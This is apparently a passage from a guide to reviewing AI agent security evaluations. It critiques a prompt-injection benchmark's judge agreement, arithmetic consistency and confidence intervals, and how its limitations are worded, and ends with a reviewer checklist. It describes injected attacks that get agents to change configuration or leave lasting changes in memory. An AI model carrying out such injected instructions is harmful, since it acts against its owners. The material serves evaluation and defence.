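GPT-5.4 judged all the runs, and Bai and colleagues checked it more thoroughly than most. For Utility and ASR, they compared its labels on 360 runs with the results of programs that inspect files, settings and the simulated services. The labels matched 92.5% of the time for Utility and 89.7% for ASR. For Persistence and Detection, they compared its labels on another 300 runs with human labels, and these matched 84.3% of the time for Persistence and 85.7% for Detection.

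The 89.7% agreement means the judge and the programs disagreed on 37 runs, but the paper doesn't report in which direction. The direction matters most where the ASR is low. If the judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, about 17 of GLM-5.2's 48 successes in Nanobot are mistakes. The judge also saw the success criteria that the programs apply, so the comparison tests whether the judge can apply given criteria but provides little evidence about whether the criteria capture the harm.

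The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For Utility, κ is 0.83, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On average, the judge marked the owner's task complete in about 92% of runs. If the programs did so at the same rate, they would agree with the judge by chance about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²), and 92.5% agreement would give a κ of about 0.5. A κ of 0.83 would require the judge to have marked the task complete in no more than about 73% of the sampled runs, but the lowest Utility for any pairing is 75.0%.

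The sample may include extra failures by design. That would be sensible, since it gives the judge more difficult cases, but then the 92.5% wouldn't apply to an ordinary mix of runs. The calculation may also contain an error. A table of how many runs each side labelled as successes and failures would resolve this and give the judge's two error rates.

An even better remedy would be to publish the ASR measured by the programs next to the ASR measured by the judge. This would require no new tests, because the programs exist for every case and, according to the appendix, ran on every run.

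### Checking whether the percentages are possible

With 384 runs, 290 successes give 75.52% and 291 give 75.78%, so the 75.59% reported for GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw can't come from all 384 runs. It does match 288 successes in 381 runs. The table applies the same check to the other figures for this pairing.

| Measure | Reported | Nearest values with 384 runs | Nearest values with 381 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
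| ASR | 75.59% | 75.52%, 75.78% | 75.59% (288 runs) |
| Utility | 92.65% | 92.45%, 92.71% | 92.65% (353 runs) |
| Detection | 74.02% | 73.96%, 74.22% | 74.02% (282 runs) |
| Persistence | 20.63% | 20.57%, 20.83% | 20.47%, 20.73% |

Three of the four fit 381 exactly, so three runs are probably missing. There may be an innocent reason, since the appendix says the authors excluded runs in which the provider's service failed or the judge's answer was unreadable. They list this among their limitations but don't give the number of excluded runs for any pairing. Persistence fits neither total. Perhaps some runs had no Persistence label, or somebody mistyped a digit. The paper also describes its rates both as pooled over all runs and as the mean of the three repetitions. These differ slightly when the repetitions have different numbers of runs, and the mean of the repetitions needn't match any whole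 number of successes.

Psychologists use a similar check on averages of whole numbers. *The GRIM Test* applied it to 71 articles and found at least one apparently impossible average in 36 of them. The check needs small samples and precise figures. With 384 runs, only about 4% of percentages with two decimal places are possible, so the check will usually catch a wrong total. With one decimal place, about 38% are possible, and the check would miss many errors.

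Missing runs don't always matter. The ASR would be 75.0% if the three lost GPT-5.5 runs were all failed attacks and 75.8% if they were all successful.

Another sum suggests that the losses may be larger elsewhere. The paper reports that agents in Nanobot completed the owner's task unsafely in 38% of runs and safely in 51%, a total of 89%. If each model had the same number of runs, this total should match the four models' average Utility, which is about 87.6%. Rounding can't explain the gap, but it would close if DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the lowest Utility, were missing about 80 of its 384 runs. Its true ASR for the full set could then be anywhere from about 29% to 51%, instead of the reported 37.3%. There may be a more ordinary explanation, such as a difference in how the chart was built.

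None of this suggests misconduct. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for spotting fabricated data, stress that an anomaly alone isn't enough to conclude that anyone did anything wrong. The reviewer should first look for a newer version of the paper, because the authors may already have fixed the problem, and then ask a neutral question:

"The ASR of 75.59% for GPT-5.5 doesn't match a whole number of successes in 384 runs, but it fits 288 of 381. How many runs did you score for each pairing and each measure, and did you pool the three repetitions or average them?"

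### Three repetitions of the same cases

GLM-5.2's 12.6% rate in Nanobot has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which shows how much the rate moved between three repetitions of the same 128 cases. If a case usually ends the same way each time, the 384 runs give little more information than 128 would, and the 95% interval for similar cases is roughly 7% to 18%. A reader who mistakes the standard deviation for a margin of error might expect about 9% to 16%.

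Bai and colleagues say that these figures aren't standard errors, and that the intervals in their comparison of phases don't account for the correlation between repeated runs of the same case. They could have calculated intervals that treat each case as a cluster.

The difference between 54.7% and 12.6% is about 42 points, give or take 10, so it remains clear even with the wider interval. But the interval is too wide to show which of two systems with close rates is safer, such as GLM-5.2 in Nanobot (12.6%) and MiniMax M3 in Hermes (14.8%).

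The evidence that configuration is the most vulnerable phase is weaker than it looks, because all three harnesses ran the same 22 configuration cases. Configuration had the highest average ASR in all three, but if those attacks happened to be easy, they would have been easy in every harness. This is plausible, since the authors say that a configuration attack usually needs the agent to change only one value in a file it is already editing.

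### Deciding which gaps matter

The reviewer can rank a gap by asking what would happen to the claim if the missing answer turned out badly. If the claim would be false, the gap defeats it until somebody supplies the answer. If it would still be true, but of fewer systems or attackers, the gap narrows it. If hardly anything would change, the authors only need to disclose the missing fact. This ranking only sets priorities, and the review should still treat the answer as unknown.

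The same gap can belong to different groups, depending on the claim. Using fixed attacks doesn't weaken the finding that every pairing is vulnerable, because stronger attacks would only add to the successes. But results from fixed attacks can't support a sales page's claim that GLM-5.2 in Nanobot is safe against prompt injection, which Bai and colleagues never claim.

| Claim | Gap | Effect | Response |
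|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 in Nanobot is safe against prompt injection (a seller's claim) | Nobody adapted the attacks | Defeats it | Reject the claim |
| The harness alone made GLM-5.2 four times less safe | Thinking settings may have differed | Defeats it for now | Run a small test |
| Attacks succeed in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs | Fixed attacks, simulated services, owners who vouch for files | Narrows it | Reword: "on these 128 cases" |
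| Configuration is the most vulnerable phase | 22 cases, whose attacks may be easier | Narrows it | Reword: "in this benchmark" |
| The judge is reliable | No separate error rates, and a κ that doesn't fit | Narrows it | Request the counts and the programs' results |
| GPT-5.5's ASR is 75.59% | Three runs probably missing | Disclosure only | Request the number of runs |

A reviewer could reject a claim in this paper and still recommend publishing it after changes to a few sentences, because its central finding holds. Other teams have also found large differences between pairings. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 16.9% of the time in Claude Code and 4.0% in Codex, again with the model unchanged.

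The reviewer should ask for data before asking for new tests, because providing data takes the authors less work and sometimes makes a test unnecessary. Any new test should be just large enough to answer the question. For the thinking setting, the reviewer could take 50 cases and run GLM-5.2 on each in OpenClaw and Nanobot, with thinking on and off, for 200 runs in total. If the gap comes from the setting, the ASR in OpenClaw should fall from around 55% to about 13% when thinking is on; if it comes from the harness, the ASR should hardly change. Fifty cases are enough to distinguish those two outcomes, but an effect in between would need more. The authors promise to release the cases and the software that connects them to each harness, so the reviewer may be able to run this test without their help.

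### Wording the limitation

A useful limitation states what the result holds for, what it doesn't show, and what would settle the question. *ShellBench* (2026), which compares harnesses on everyday tasks, comes close in a single sentence. It warns that its comparisons can't identify the cause of a gap between harnesses, because each harness has its own prompt, tools and runtime.

For the fixed attacks in Bai and colleagues' paper, the full form could be:

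"We measured the success rates with 128 attacks that we wrote in advance and used unchanged on every pairing, so the rates don't show how often an attacker who adapts to one pairing would succeed. Running adaptive attacks on GLM-5.2 in Nanobot and reporting the success rate after 10 and 100 attempts would measure this."

For the comparison between harnesses:

"GLM-5.2's rate was 54.7% in OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting and 12.6% in Nanobot at the provider's default. These rates don't show that the harness caused the difference, because the thinking setting may also have contributed. Running the same cases in both harnesses, with thinking on and then off, would show how much the setting contributed."

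For lasting changes:

"The 18.8% covers changes that the judge found in memory, settings or other saved data at the end of a run. It doesn't measure whether those changes would cause harm later. Starting a new session from the saved data, with an ordinary request, would show whether they do."

Each of these limitations is tied to a specific figure, so it can't be mistaken for a general apology. Giving the direction of the error also helps, where it is known. The authors can say that the reported rates probably understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the attacks were fixed, but they shouldn't guess which way the simulated services skew the results.

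Here is a badly written limitation, invented but familiar:

"Our benchmark covers a limited number of cases and models, and results may differ in real-world settings. We plan to expand it in future work."

This is true of every evaluation ever published, so it tells the reader nothing about this one. It doesn't say which result might differ or why. The promise of future work also suggests that more cases would solve the problem, when the trouble may lie in how the authors chose the cases. If the writer was worried about the comparison of phases, a corrected version would be:

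"Attacks on the configuration phase had the highest average success rate, based on 22 cases we wrote and ran on four models in three harnesses. This doesn't show that configuration is the riskiest phase in ordinary use, because our attacks on other phases may have been harder to carry out. Independent writers could settle this with new cases whose attacks need a similar number of steps in each phase."

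The corrected version is more than twice as long. If space is short, limitations that only need to be disclosed should go in an appendix, while those that narrow the main claim should stay next to it, ideally in the abstract. Bai and colleagues' limitations are mostly well written, but they come at the end of the appendix, so someone who reads only the abstract will see none of them.

### The checklist

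Each row begins with the title of the section that gives the reasoning.

| Section | Questions to answer | If the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the claim and what the report leaves out | What exactly do the evaluators claim, about which configuration? Is it that an attack exists, a rate, a comparison, a working defence or fitness for deployment? | Reword the claim to match the test |
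| Checking the assumed attacker and the strength of the attacks | What could the attacker see, change and spend? Did anyone adapt the attacks to this system, and over how many attempts? | Reject claims of robustness; limit rates to the attacks tested |
| Checking the test environment | Which tools, permissions and approvals differed from real use? How often did the model suspect a test? What could the agent reach? | Limit the result to the test environment and give the direction of the error if known |
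| Checking how success and harm were judged | What counted as success? How often did the judge miss harm or see it wrongly? Could the agent do the harmless version of each task? What was benign utility? | Request the judge's error counts, or have people check a sample |
| Reading an attack success rate and its uncertainty | Successes out of what? How many separate tasks, and how many runs of each? Does the interval treat repeated runs as clusters? | Request results for each task and recalculate |
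| Checking whether results hold across configurations and repeated runs | Are the versions, settings and dates on record? Did anything else change along with the model or harness? Has anyone repeated the test? | Limit the result to one configuration, or run a small test |
| Extra checks for systems of several agents | Did the evaluators also test the agents alone? Is the rate per run, per agent or per message? Does harm remain after its source is gone? | Reject claims that interaction caused the harm |
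| Writing the missing limitations: a worked review | Is each percentage possible with the stated number of runs? Do the totals agree with one another? Is there a newer version? | Ask how many runs were scored, without alleging anything |
| | Would a bad answer defeat the claim, narrow it or barely change it? | Reject or test it, reword it, or ask for disclosure |
| | Does each limitation say what the result holds for, what it doesn't show and what would settle it? | Rewrite it |
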